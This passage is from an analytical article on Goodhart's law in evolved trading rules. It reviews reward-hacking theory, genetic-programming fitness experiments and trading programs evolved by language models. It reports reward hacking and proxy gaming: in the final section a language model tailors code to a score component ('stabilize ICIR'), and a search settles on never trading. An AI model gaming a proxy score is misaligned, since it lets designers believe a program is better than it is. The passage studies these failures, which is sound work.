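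Stronger selection widens the gap less when the candidates are better. *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to propose changes to trading programs, and argues that these proposals are not random because they draw on the models' financial knowledge. If so, candidates should improve on held-out data as the search continues. If the search is only selecting lucky candidates, held-out results should stay flat or get worse while scores on the design window rise.

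### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A longer price history reduces the effect of luck on the score, but other gaps between score and goal would remain even with unlimited data. Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants, and only one, which they call regressional, includes luck.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. This difference can be entirely systematic, in which case more price data would not correct it. For example, if a search ranks trading rules by profit before costs, an unusual number of its top candidates will trade often, because the score counts the money they would pay in costs as profit.

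Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes candidates into a range where the usual relationship between score and goal breaks down. For example, suppose a trading rule earns 0.4% per trade after fees in the backtest, but each million dollars in a real order moves the price against the buyer by another 0.1%. An order of $1 million earns $4,000 in the backtest and $3,000 in the market. An order of $2 million earns $8,000 in the backtest and $4,000 in the market. At $6 million, the backtest shows a profit of $24,000, but the real order loses $12,000. Kvasiuk and colleagues warn that a search without realistic price impact will systematically choose oversized positions, and they included price impact in their simulator. Leaving it out is an evaluator fault that may do little harm until a search starts to exploit it.

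The relationship can also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a broker closes any account that loses half its value, and the backtest doesn't model this. At four times leverage, a temporary 10% fall costs 40% of the account, and the backtest is still accurate. At six times leverage, the same fall would cost 60%, so the broker closes the account before the price recovers, but the backtest still includes the recovery in the rule's score.

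In causal Goodhart, someone acts on a quantity that used to accompany the goal but does not cause it. A score based on many trades is usually more reliable, but not if a trading rule raises the count by splitting each trade into four. The action can also change the system. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills, which slow the wind that their builders measured beforehand. Similarly, a fund that buys on a price signal can push up the price and use up the opportunity.

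They reserve the causal variant for such interventions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of scoring models for chatbot answers, also applies that label to selection. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selection then favors longer answers that are no better. According to the study, this should look much like regressional Goodhart in its data. An evolutionary search may be a borderline case, since it selects among rules but also builds new ones from the parts that scored well.

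Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different aims. A seller who knows a marketplace ranks strategies by Sharpe ratio can submit ones that collect option premiums. Other traders who learn when a fund's rule will buy can buy first. The evolved rule is not such a party, but the people who submit it or trade against it may be.

### Attributes left out of the score

Selection often worsens qualities that the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows why. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually requires less of another. A machine gradually improves a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes.

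Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could raise the score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

Their example has four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the person values their sum. Suppose the two attributes in the proxy start at 3 each and the two omitted ones at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the machine shifts resources to the proxy's attributes, the total rises to 20 when all four equal 5. If it continues until the omitted attributes reach zero, the proxy's attributes reach 7.1 each and the total falls to 14.1. The proxy score rises throughout, from 6 to 10 to 14.1, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

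For a trading rule, the omitted attributes might include resistance to a crash and how much money the strategy can handle. The result applies where these attributes compete with measured profit, as when a rule collects larger premiums by accepting larger rare losses. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that even driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may be optimal, because the gains elsewhere can be worth more.

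A second theorem states that any incomplete proxy eventually leads to an arbitrarily large loss if two conditions hold. The first is that taking any attribute to an extreme eventually brings the person's total below any given level. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough for this to happen. How far it can fall matters in trading. An investor who buys shares without borrowing can lose at most the investment, but a short seller's losses have no limit because the price can keep rising.

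### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question: when can a higher score never mean a worse result? They call a proxy and a true objective hackable if there are two candidates that they rank in opposite orders:

score(A) < score(B) and goal(A) > goal(B)

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still be less detailed than the goal, because it may give two candidates the same score when one is better.

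Their main theorem covers sets of candidates that can vary continuously in every direction, such as rules that can trade with any probability in each situation. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all candidates exactly as the true objective does, unless one of the two gives every candidate the same value. An unhackable proxy therefore cannot be a useful simplification of the true objective. The proof relies on both objectives being weighted sums of how often the candidate takes each action in each situation.

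Suppose a day invested in a calm market is worth 3 to the designer and 3 in the score, while a day invested in a turbulent market is worth 1 to the designer and 2 in the score. Adding days of either kind raises both totals, but replacing one calm day with two turbulent ones raises the score by 1 and lowers the value to the designer by 1. Some exchange of this kind exists unless the two sets of weights are proportional, and a continuous set of rules allows it. The argument applies to total profit when trades do not affect prices, but not directly to the Sharpe ratio, which is not a weighted sum.

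A finite set of rules can be unhackable because the harmful exchange may not be available. Suppose there are as many calm days as turbulent ones, and a rule must invest on either all or none of the days of each kind. The only options are to invest never, in turbulent markets, in calm markets, or always. The designer values these at 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the score gives them 0, 2, 3 and 5. Both rank the options in the same order, so the pair is unhackable.

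Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of candidates, at least two of which behave differently, has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the goal. Their proof starts with the true objective and gradually shifts its weights towards those of an objective that reverses the ranking of some pair. Because the set is finite, two candidates must tie before any pair reverses. At that point, the proxy no longer distinguishes between those two candidates, but it still ranks no pair in the wrong order.

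Genetic programming usually searches a finite set, since the trees have a maximum size and a computer stores numbers with limited precision. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists for such a set, but the designer's formula may not be one, and a set of billions of trees will probably contain many near-copies that allow small exchanges. Still, Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked, because a search may never reach a pair of trees that the score ranks in the wrong order.

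### When selection helps, stalls or harms

How well a score holds up under strong selection depends largely on how often it contains very large errors. A normal distribution has a light tail, so a value at least six standard deviations above the mean turns up only about once in a billion draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the odds of extreme values fall more slowly than any exponential curve, and a single huge value can outweigh all the others.

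*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as the sum of true value and error, and examines the candidates that score above a rising threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently light tail, the survivors' expected true value keeps growing without limit, provided true value itself has no upper limit. If the error has a much heavier tail than true value, the survivors' expected true value returns to the average of all candidates, so extremely strong selection does no better than picking at random. This happens because an enormous score then almost always comes from an enormous error, which is unrelated to skill.

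A rare fault in a backtest can have the same effect. In the earlier example with real skill, suppose one rule in 1,000 benefits from a data error that lifts its score above that of every unaffected rule, and that these errors vary so widely in size that skill has no bearing on the ranking among the affected rules. As the number of candidates grows, the winner's score keeps rising, but its expected true Sharpe ratio rises from about 0.26 with 10 candidates to 0.38 with 100, then falls to 0.20 with 1,000 and practically zero with 10,000.

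*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further selection becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error in the score is exponentially distributed, the expected goal value rises with stronger selection and then levels off. If the error instead follows a heavy-tailed power law, the expected goal value rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. Worse candidates need a larger error to pass a high threshold, and power-law errors that pass a higher bar tend to exceed it by more. Among the candidates that pass the threshold, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher.

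Even a high correlation between score and goal does not always make strong selection safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors in the score follow a power law and the correlation is 0.9, keeping fewer than the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 is enough, by their rule of thumb, to select as few as about one candidate in 50 billion. The score also remains an excellent guide at the top if a few candidates are extraordinarily good and the errors have a thinner tail than the goal.

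Luck in a Sharpe ratio probably has fairly light tails, because the ratio averages over many days and a large gain also raises the standard deviation. If a rule has one enormous gain in five years and earns nothing on every other day, its ratio is only about 0.45, however large the gain. Net profit has no such limit. However, a faulty backtest that repeatedly credits false gains can produce an almost unlimited Sharpe ratio, so errors from evaluator faults can be heavy-tailed even if luck is light-tailed.

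Capping the score would remove extreme errors, but Kwa and colleagues point out that it would also give a stock-trading system no reason to consider very large gains or losses. The earlier strategy, with a 1% monthly risk of ruin, has an expected return of −0.01%. Capping each monthly gain or loss at 10% raises its expected scored return to 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 10%, or 0.89%, which makes a slightly losing strategy look excellent.

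### Errors that depend on the goal

Many of these reassuring results assume that the error is independent of true value. That may not hold in trading, because a backtest without a crash overrates the strategies that would do worst in one. The worst strategies may therefore have the largest errors.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For normally distributed goals and errors, they show that the expected goal among candidates with a score above a high threshold m is roughly

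(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and selection keeps improving the goal, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates falls to zero. They call this benign Goodhart.

The earlier trading example does not meet that condition, because luck has a variance of 0.20 and skill only 0.09. With independent errors, the fraction is still positive, at 31%. But suppose the score's errors have the same variance and a correlation of −0.8 with true skill, so that bad rules usually score higher than they should. The fraction becomes −23%. Even without heavy tails, the best of 100 rules then shows a Sharpe ratio of about 0.69 but has an expected true value of −0.16, which is worse than a random choice.

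The gap can widen even when the errors average zero at every level of skill. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a standard normal curve, and only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error, which is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come mostly from near-average candidates with large errors, so the expected true value among the top scores goes to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with some heavy-tailed errors, the expected true value can fall without limit. A heavier tail is not always worse, though, because Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal reaches its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail.

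In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the score and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across many versions of a recommendation algorithm. The score differed from the goal only in underestimating how quickly users' preferences would follow what they had already seen. Among 100,000 versions, the highest goal value was 56,539, but the version with the highest score had a goal value of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about practice, but it shows that the top-scoring version can do badly on the goal even when score and goal are strongly correlated overall.

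### Repairable error or permanent limit?

On one view, each loophole is a mistake that the designer can correct. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, acknowledge that most reported cases have been benign and that changing the objective typically resolves them. Theory offers some support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who regularly updates an incomplete proxy can gain from the process. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) defines a proxy as hackable only if optimising it leads to a worse result than some reference policy, which is a weaker definition than that of Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repaired objectives are not hackable in this sense.

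For an investor, it is often more useful to know whether the top-ranked trading rule reliably beats an index fund after costs than whether the score ranks every pair of rules correctly. If the winner beats the fund, a few misordered pairs among the losers do not matter.

The opposing view is that repairs cannot keep up with selection. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising an evaluation with a finite number of dimensions must neglect the qualities the evaluation omits. Adding dimensions helps as long as the agent cannot affect the evaluation itself. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures, without proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start to produce work that is harder to evaluate.

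Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities to the right degree gives valuable results. The theorem concerns highly capable systems in complex environments, so it has little bearing on a 100-node rule that can only buy or sell an index, although such a rule can still ruin its owner financially.

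Much of the disagreement is therefore about the strength of selection. Repairs may be adequate for a search of a few hundred candidates but fail for a search of a million, because the larger search can reach rarer errors. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learned model picked the best of N answers. The true quality of the picked answers peaked at about N = 512 and fell to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the model's own score for them kept rising. When the researchers selected by executing the answers instead, quality kept improving as N grew and reached 0.83.

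The researchers could find the peak because they could reliably measure the quality of every answer. The designer of a trading rule would have to wait for future returns, and even five years of returns would leave a standard error of 0.45.

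## Genetic programming experiments with different fitness functions

Researchers have evolved trading rules with many different fitness functions since the 1990s, and most then tested the best rules on later prices. Few changed only the fitness function; most also changed the data, the trading costs or the building blocks of the rules.

### Excess return over the index

Allen and Karjalainen evolved trading rules for excess return. On held-out data, with a cost of 0.25% per trade, the rules trailed the S&P 500 by about two percentage points a year. However, the index returned on average 0.07 percentage points more on the 57.5% of days when the rules kept the investor in the market than on the other days. If each of the rules' 3.8 trades a year was a round trip, trading costs were about 1.9 points a year, nearly the whole shortfall.

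The winning rules also tended to be in the market when prices were calm, although the score contained no term for volatility. A cautious investor might value this tendency, so a risk-adjusted score could have favoured the rules more. Christopher Neely tried several kinds of risk adjustment on the S&P 500 in 1999. *GP-evolved Technical Trading Rules Can Outperform Buy and Hold* reports that the rules then compared better with the index but still did not beat it. The choice of market may have mattered more. *Co-evolved Genetic Program for Stock Market Trading* (Nicholls, 2018) reports that Neely and colleagues used a similar program on currencies and found consistent, significant returns between 1981 and 1995.

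### A penalty for large rules

Lee Becker and Mukund Seshadri of Worcester Polytechnic Institute reported in 2003 that their evolved rules did beat the S&P 500. Besides changing the fitness function, they used monthly prices instead of daily ones, evolved the rules on data from 1960–1990, tested them on 1991–2002 and charged 0.5% per trade. They also removed arithmetic from the rule language, so a rule could only compare ready-made indicators, such as moving averages and recent peaks, and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Because so much differed, comparing their result with Allen and Karjalainen's cannot show which change mattered.

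Seshadri's master's thesis is more informative, because its experiments come close to changing one thing at a time. Seshadri (2003), in *Comprehensibility, Overfitting and Co-Evolution in Genetic Programming for Technical Trading Rules*, began with a simple score, the final value of $1,000 invested in 1960. He then added a penalty for deep trees:

corrected score = score × 5 / max(depth, 5)

A tree with a depth of up to five levels keeps its full score, and a tree with ten levels keeps half. An account without borrowing can't fall below zero, so multiplying the score doesn't cause the problem Menoita and Silva had with shrinking negative returns.

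Seshadri made ten runs with the penalty and ten without it, using the same random starting populations for both. The table gives the average results for these two versions and two later ones. The balance resets to $1,000 at the start of each window.

| Score and rule type | Value after 1960–1990 | Value after 1991–2002 | Runs that beat the index, 1991–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | $5,457 | $2,638 | – |
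| Final value, no penalty | $17,126 | $2,141 | 2 of 10 |
| Final value, with penalty | $11,269 | $2,812 | 6 of 10 |
| Good years, with penalty | $7,443 | $2,977 | 8 of 10 |
| Good years, with penalty, separate buy and sell rules | $14,521 | $3,142 | 10 of 10 |

Without the penalty, the winning trees had 343 nodes on average. They made three times as much as buy-and-hold in the design window but trailed buy-and-hold afterwards. With the penalty, the average winner had 10 nodes, earned less in the design window and did better afterwards. This is what selection luck would produce, since a tree with hundreds of nodes can fit many chance patterns in the price history.

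The penalty's effect is the easiest to isolate, because the data, costs, rule language and starting populations stayed the same. The evidence is still thin. A t-test on the published results gives a t-statistic of about 2.1 for the improvement, close to the customary threshold. Four of the ten runs with the penalty also produced identical results from a three-node tree, presumably the same rule each time, so the six runs that beat the index contain only three different outcomes.

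However, Nicholls reports that a complexity penalty made no significant difference in an earlier study with colleagues. That study used a genetic algorithm that switched ready-made trading rules on and off, and it penalised candidates with more rules switched on. These candidates had a fixed length and could not grow to hundreds of nodes, so there was probably less excess for a penalty to remove.

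### Counting good years

Seshadri noticed that some rules did worse in the later window as their profit in the design window rose. He suspected that they were making most of their money in a few years, and proposed a consistency term in place of the final value:

score = number of years in which the rule's return ≥ the higher of the index return and the Treasury bill return

The account resets to $1,000 at the start of each year, and the depth penalty applies as before. One passage of the thesis compares the rule with the lower of the two returns, which would be a much easier test. But the description of the experiment and the conference paper both use the higher one.

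A 50% gain multiplies the account by 1.5 whether it comes in 1961 or in 1989. Seshadri's further argument that a score based on final value gives too much weight to the early years, because their profits carry forward, is therefore mistaken. His other concern, that one extraordinary year can make up for many poor ones under compounding, is sound.

The new score also has a flaw. Buying and holding the index matches its return, so this strategy earns a point in every year when shares beat Treasury bills. To score higher, a rule has to avoid the bad years almost entirely. If the index falls 20% and bills pay 5%, a rule that loses only 2% gets no more credit than one that loses the full 20%.

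The winning rules were therefore close to buy-and-hold. In Becker and Seshadri's published runs, the rules were in the market for 93% of the held-out months and made one round trip about every two years. The rule with the best held-out result, which they printed, signals "buy" if the index has risen more over three months than over twelve, or if its latest peak is higher than an earlier trough. The second condition is true most of the time, since a recent peak usually lies above an earlier trough.

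The missing dividends also matter less because the rules were in the market most of the time. Even at a dividend yield of 4%, leaving dividends out would overstate the rules' advantage over the index by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. The average rule in those runs beat the index by about 1.2 points a year.

A more serious weakness is that this advantage comes from about ten months out of 144, the months the average rule spent in bills. In two of the ten runs, the index rose on average while the rule was out of the market, and only those two rules trailed it. Becker and Seshadri report 95% significance for the average result, but the test only measures how much results vary between runs. All ten runs were tested on the same twelve years, which ended in a long fall in share prices, and all of them might have gone differently in another twelve years.

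It is also unclear whether the consistency term helped. The score that includes it averaged $2,977 in the held-out window, only $165 more than the final-value score with the same penalty, and a t-test on the two sets of results gives about 0.5. Seshadri had also planned 150 generations for both scores, but compared the new results with the earlier runs of 100 generations. He concludes only that the new score does no worse. Still, it earned a third less in the design window without earning less in the held-out window, which suggests that much of that third was luck.

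### Separate rules for buying and selling

A single rule has to decide both when to enter the market and when to leave it. In his next experiment, Seshadri split these decisions between two trees in each candidate, a buy tree and a sell tree. The buy tree applies only when the investor is out of the market, and the sell tree only when the investor is in it. Trees exchange branches only with others of the same type, and both trees in a candidate receive the pair's full score.

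All ten pairs beat the index. The average was again only $165 higher than before, but the results varied about half as much from run to run. Seshadri then bred buyers and sellers in separate populations, scoring each tree with several partners from the other population. With five random partners, the average held-out value was $3,016. With the five best partners, the design-window value was the highest of the three arrangements, at $15,735, but the held-out value was the lowest, at $2,843. Seshadri suggests those rules fitted the design window too closely.

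On the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, however, Nicholls found that rules from cooperating populations did significantly worse than rules from a single population.

### Final profit, average profit and excess return

Nicholls's thesis contains one of the cleaner comparisons of scores. It tested three:

- the profit at the end of the period
- an average profit, which the thesis describes in one chapter as the gain per completed trade and in another as the average daily return
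- Allen and Karjalainen's compound excess return

Nicholls bred rules for 15 price series: 11 South African shares, a market index and three share price series that he reversed to supply falling markets. Each series had 500 trading days for breeding, 250 for selection and 500 held out. He ran each fitness function 30 times per series and used the same rule language, data, random seeds and starting populations for every function.

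On the held-out days, systems evolved for final profit had the highest average in eight series, those evolved for excess return in six, and those evolved for average profit in two. These counts include one tie between final profit and excess return. After correction for multiple comparisons, results differed significantly between the fitness functions in only three series. On the platinum producer Lonmin, systems evolved for average profit earned about half as much as those evolved for final profit. On Gold Fields, all three fitness functions produced losses, but systems evolved for excess return lost less than half as much as those evolved for final profit.

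Nicholls chose excess return for the rest of the thesis based on a tally of wins and losses in the breeding, selection and held-out windows, although it came last in the selection window. Nicholls therefore used the held-out data to help choose the score. The final trading tests cover the same exchange and the same years, April 2003 to June 2008, so they were probably not a wholly fresh test of excess return. In those tests, the rules beat buy-and-hold significantly when the market was falling but did not differ significantly from it when the market was rising.

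The comparison also left out trading fees, so it can't show which score best discourages needless trading. On Impala Platinum, all 30 runs that used excess return as the score earned exactly the same held-out profit, most likely because every winning program just held the share. The choice between these scores hardly matters when a simple policy does that well.

*The GT-Score* (February 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It proposes a score meant to reduce overfitting and compares it with the Sharpe ratio, the Sortino ratio and simple profit. The study tuned the settings of three strategies on 50 assets, with 15 random seeds for each combination of strategy, asset and score, or 9,000 optimisations in all. Tuning settings is a narrower search than breeding whole rules, but the strategies and data stay fixed while the score changes.

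| Score | Average return, design window | Average return, held-out window | Held-out return ÷ design return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-Score | 237.8% | 43.6% | 0.183 |
| Sharpe ratio | 395.6% | 46.3% | 0.117 |
| Sortino ratio | 421.4% | 49.3% | 0.117 |
| Simple profit | 428.0% | 49.5% | 0.116 |

*The GT-Score* presents the last column as its main finding, since strategies selected with the new score kept a 56% larger share of their design-window return. But an investor earns the held-out return, which was lowest for the new score. The ratio is also a proxy, and a designer could satisfy it with a poor strategy. For example, a strategy that returns 5% in both windows has a ratio of 1. A better argument for the new score is that its held-out results varied less, with a standard deviation of 62.6% against 76.2% for simple profit. The average return divided by the standard deviation was also slightly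 higher, at 0.70 against 0.65.

### Win rates, profit targets and trade counts

Some designers reward the share of trades that make money. In *Genetic Algorithm Based Trading System Design*, Tymerski, Ott and Greenwood (2016) compared such a score with the Sharpe ratio. Their genetic algorithm chose technical indicators and their settings, and they also tested exit rules based on a holding time or a profit target. They report that the Sharpe ratio, and a score for the probability of winning combined with a profit target, both helped raise the win rate and overall profit. They describe the resulting strategies as highly competitive with buy-and-hold, which is a weaker claim than saying they beat it.

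A profit target can raise the win rate without any forecasting ability. Suppose a share rises or falls by $1 each day with equal odds, and an investor sells after a $1 gain or after 15 days, whichever comes first. About 80% of the trades win $1. The other 20% lose $4.09 on average, so the expected profit is zero. So when the exit rule contains a profit target, a higher win rate is weak evidence that a fitness function is good, and overall profit is the better test.

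Exit rules also affect how often a strategy trades. Long, Kampouridis and Papastylianou (2025) evolved only the decision to buy in *Multi-objective genetic programming-based algorithmic trading*. A fixed rule sells the share after a set gain of between 1% and 20%, or after a set period of 1, 5 or 15 days, whichever comes first. An evolved rule therefore cannot buy once and hold for years, even if doing so would score well. There is no matching limit on losses, so this exit rule also tends to produce frequent small gains and occasional larger losses.

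One of their measures, total return, also rewards making more trades. They define it as the sum of the profits on all trades divided by the first purchase price. If two rules both earn about 2% per trade, the one that makes 20 trades has roughly four times the total return of the one that makes five. The measure resembles a frequency term, but additional trades raise it only if they make money after costs.

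EDDIE, a genetic programming system first used to forecast horse races, shows why trading costs matter. Jin Li and Edward Tsang later applied it to financial markets with mixed results. Nicholls reports that it was good at making many trades with small margins, but the number of trades made its trading costs high. When Li and Tsang required larger margins, the system failed to take advantage of changes in the market.

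### Pareto selection step by step

A designer who wants both high returns and low risk can combine them in one formula, such as the Sharpe ratio, which fixes how much extra return makes up for extra risk. Pareto selection compares rules on each measure separately and keeps a range of compromises, so the designer can choose the trade-off later.

One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Take six rules with two measures:

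| Rule | Return | Risk | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 9% | 1 |
| B | 10% | 6% | 1 |
| C | 6% | 3% | 1 |
| D | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| E | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| F | 5% | 8% | 3 |

B dominates E because it has a higher return and lower risk. No rule dominates A, B, C or D, so these four form the first front, also called the Pareto front. Once they are removed, only E is undominated, so it forms the second front, and F forms the third.

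Long and colleagues used NSGA-II, a standard algorithm that turns this ranking into a method of breeding. To choose a parent, it draws rules at random and takes the one from the better front. If they come from the same front, it takes the one with the larger crowding distance, which measures how far apart a rule's two neighbours on the front are. C's neighbours are D and B. They differ by 9 points of return, out of a range of 11, and by 5 points of risk, out of a range of 8:

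crowding distance of C = 9/11 + 5/8 = 1.44

The figure for B is 1.30. A and D are at the ends of the front and receive the maximum of 2. This preference keeps the population spread along the front and stops it from converging on one kind of rule.

Crossover and mutation then produce as many children as there are parents. The algorithm pools both groups, sorts the pool into fronts again and keeps the better half, using crowding distance to choose among the rules on the last front if only some of them fit. If only three of the six rules above could survive, they would be A, D and C. B would be dropped, even though many investors might prefer it to the other three.

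Pareto selection does not by itself filter out rules that score well by luck. All the measures are computed from the same price history, and a lucky result on one of them can be enough to put a rule on the Pareto front.

### Choosing one rule from the front

An investor usually wants one strategy, and a front can contain dozens. Long and colleagues choose with a formula that they call a modified Sharpe ratio:

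choice score = (total return + 1)ᵃ × (return per trade + 1)ᵇ / (risk + 1)ᶜ

They first rescale each measure so that it runs from 0 to 1 along the front. The weights a, b and c add up to 1 and express the trader's preferences. With only return and risk, the four rules on the example's first front get these scores:

| Weight on return | Weight on risk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | **2.00** | 1.82 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
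| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.15 | **1.18** | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | **1.08** | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.80 | **1.00** |

Each of the four rules wins under some set of weights, and changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 is enough to replace C with B. The designer still has to decide how to weigh return against risk, but deciding later helps because the designer can see the available compromises first. Any quality that neither the measures nor the choice score includes is still missing from the result.

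The risk measure is the standard deviation of returns per trade, so it ignores how far a position falls before it is sold. A rule that makes only two trades with nearly equal returns appears almost free of risk.

### Three objectives against one

Long and colleagues called their system MOO3, for its three objectives: total return, average return per trade and risk. They tested it on 100 shares and 10 indices from ten stock indices and exchanges, using daily prices from November 2010 to November 2020. They held out the last fifth of each series, about two years. For comparison, they ran an ordinary search that used the choice score directly as its fitness function. Both searches used the same data, costs and rule language, and each ran 50 times per series for every set of weights.

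The table shows the average total return on the held-out data. The last column gives the p-value from a test of whether the two sets of 110 results have the same distribution.

| Weights (total return, return per trade, risk) | Single score | MOO3 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 47.4% | 61.3% | 0.31 |
| ½, ½, 0 | 38.8% | 51.9% | 0.31 |
| ½, 0, ½ | 40.1% | 41.6% | 0.51 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 44.7% | 50.5% | 0.73 |
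| 0, 1, 0 | 29.5% | 48.3% | 0.003 |
| 0, ½, ½ | 11.9% | 29.5% | below 0.001 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3.2% | 15.2% | below 0.001 |

MOO3 has the higher average in every row, but the difference is significant only in the last three, where total return has no weight. In these rows, the single-score search did not optimise total return, while MOO3 optimised it throughout the search and excluded it only from the final choice. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument that optimising a proxy comes at the expense of whatever the proxy omits. The search that scored only risk produced a median return slightly below zero.

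Some evidence also suggests that MOO3 searches better when both methods have the same aim. A second test ranks 14 versions of the two systems on each series. When total return alone decided the choice, MOO3 had an average rank of 4.0 by total return, against 6.0 for the single-score search with the same aim, a significant difference. Long and colleagues call this somewhat surprising. A plausible explanation is that a varied population is less likely to get stuck on one early success. But the two searches differ both in the number of measures and in how they select parents and survivors, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

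Buy-and-hold earned 41.1% on average over the held-out period, but one series that gained more than 1,700% raised that average, and the median was 11.4%. With total return as the selection criterion, MOO3 averaged 61.3%, with a median of 41.7%. Its simulated trades cost 0.025% each, a tenth of Allen and Karjalainen's figure, and the simulation left out delays and unfavourable price movements. However, dividing the average total return by the average return per trade suggests only about 19 trades in two years. At 0.25% per trade, the additional cost would be roughly 9 percentage points, which would still leave MOO3 ahead of buy-and-hold.

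The p-values probably overstate the evidence because half of the ten groups are American, many of the shares rise and fall together, and all the tests cover the same two years. Every series runs for the full ten years, which introduces survivorship bias. This bias should affect the comparison between the two searches less than the level of their returns.

### Trial counts and reused test periods

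Several of these studies describe the size of the search, but readers have to calculate the number of trials themselves. Seshadri replaced half of a population of 150 in each generation, so a run of 100 generations scored about 7,650 trees. The conference paper gives a population of 500, which would raise the total to 25,500, the same as in Allen and Karjalainen's longest runs. MOO3 also scores about 25,500 rules in a run of 50 generations.

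Long and colleagues also tuned the selling rule and one other parameter. They tried 60 combinations five times for each series and each set of weights, or 33,000 runs per set of weights. If those runs were as large as the final ones, they scored more than seven million rules for a single share before the final runs began.

These numbers would make any design-window score almost worthless as a forecast. They do not bias the held-out averages for MOO3, because Long and colleagues tuned on earlier data and averaged all 50 final runs instead of picking a winner by its held-out return. The smaller studies are more exposed to this bias. Seshadri devised the consistency term after seeing results from 1991–2002 and tested it on the same years. Seshadri then used this held-out window again to compare three ways of pairing buy and sell rules, so by the last experiment it had influenced the choice of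 method.

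## Trading programs evolved by language models

Crossover and mutation alter the branches of a trading rule without any information about what those branches do. In several recent systems, a language model instead receives a trading program's code and backtest results and writes a revised version. The rest of the cycle stays much the same.

The candidates are now whole programs, usually in Python. Allen and Karjalainen's trees could only decide whether to hold the index. The programs that Kvasiuk and colleagues evolved for bitcoin also choose the size and price of every order, and some keep running averages of their earlier forecasts. A program that controls more of a trade can profit from more of the simulator's simplifications.

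The changes a language model proposes draw on what its training text says about markets. Across Kvasiuk and colleagues' five runs, 40% of Gemini 3 Pro's changes improved on the parent program's score, compared with 8% of GPT-5.2's. The study didn't compare these with random changes, so the rates cannot show how much the model's knowledge of markets helps. That knowledge can also compromise a held-out window, because a model trained on text from 2024 may have learned which shares did well that year, even if the search never scored a candidate on 2024 prices.

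The model also sees past scores, so its proposals can aim at the score directly. In one run, Kvasiuk and colleagues evolved features, which are the inputs to a forecast of bitcoin returns, with the fitness function

score = 0.4 × R² + 0.3 × IC + 0.3 × ICIR / 5

R² is the share of the variation in returns that the forecast explains. IC is the average daily rank correlation between forecasts and returns, and ICIR is that average divided by the correlation's day-to-day standard deviation. The winning features had an R² of 0.0043, an IC of 0.110 and an ICIR of 1.56, which contributed 0.002, 0.033 and 0.094 to the score. R² has the largest weight but supplied only about 1% of the score, while ICIR supplied almost three quarters. The language model added a step that limits extreme feature values and wrote in a code comment that its purpose was to "stabilize ICIR". A random mutation could not have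 been aimed at ICIR in this way. The step may well help a trader too, since extreme values can distort a forecast.

### The program that never trades

In *AlgoEvolve*, Sharma and Shroff (2026) evolved programs that trade five unnamed shares a day on a paper-trading platform. The programs receive prices every five minutes, each position closes after 50 minutes, and the platform deducts 0.1% for costs.

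In preliminary trials with Pareto selection, the search found that not trading was an optimum, because it satisfied the risk constraints perfectly. Sharma and Shroff then changed the fitness function to a weighted sum:

score = 0.7 × total return + 0.3 × consistency

Consistency is the share of assets on which the strategy beats the median market performance. In a rising market, a program that never trades falls behind the median and loses the consistency points.

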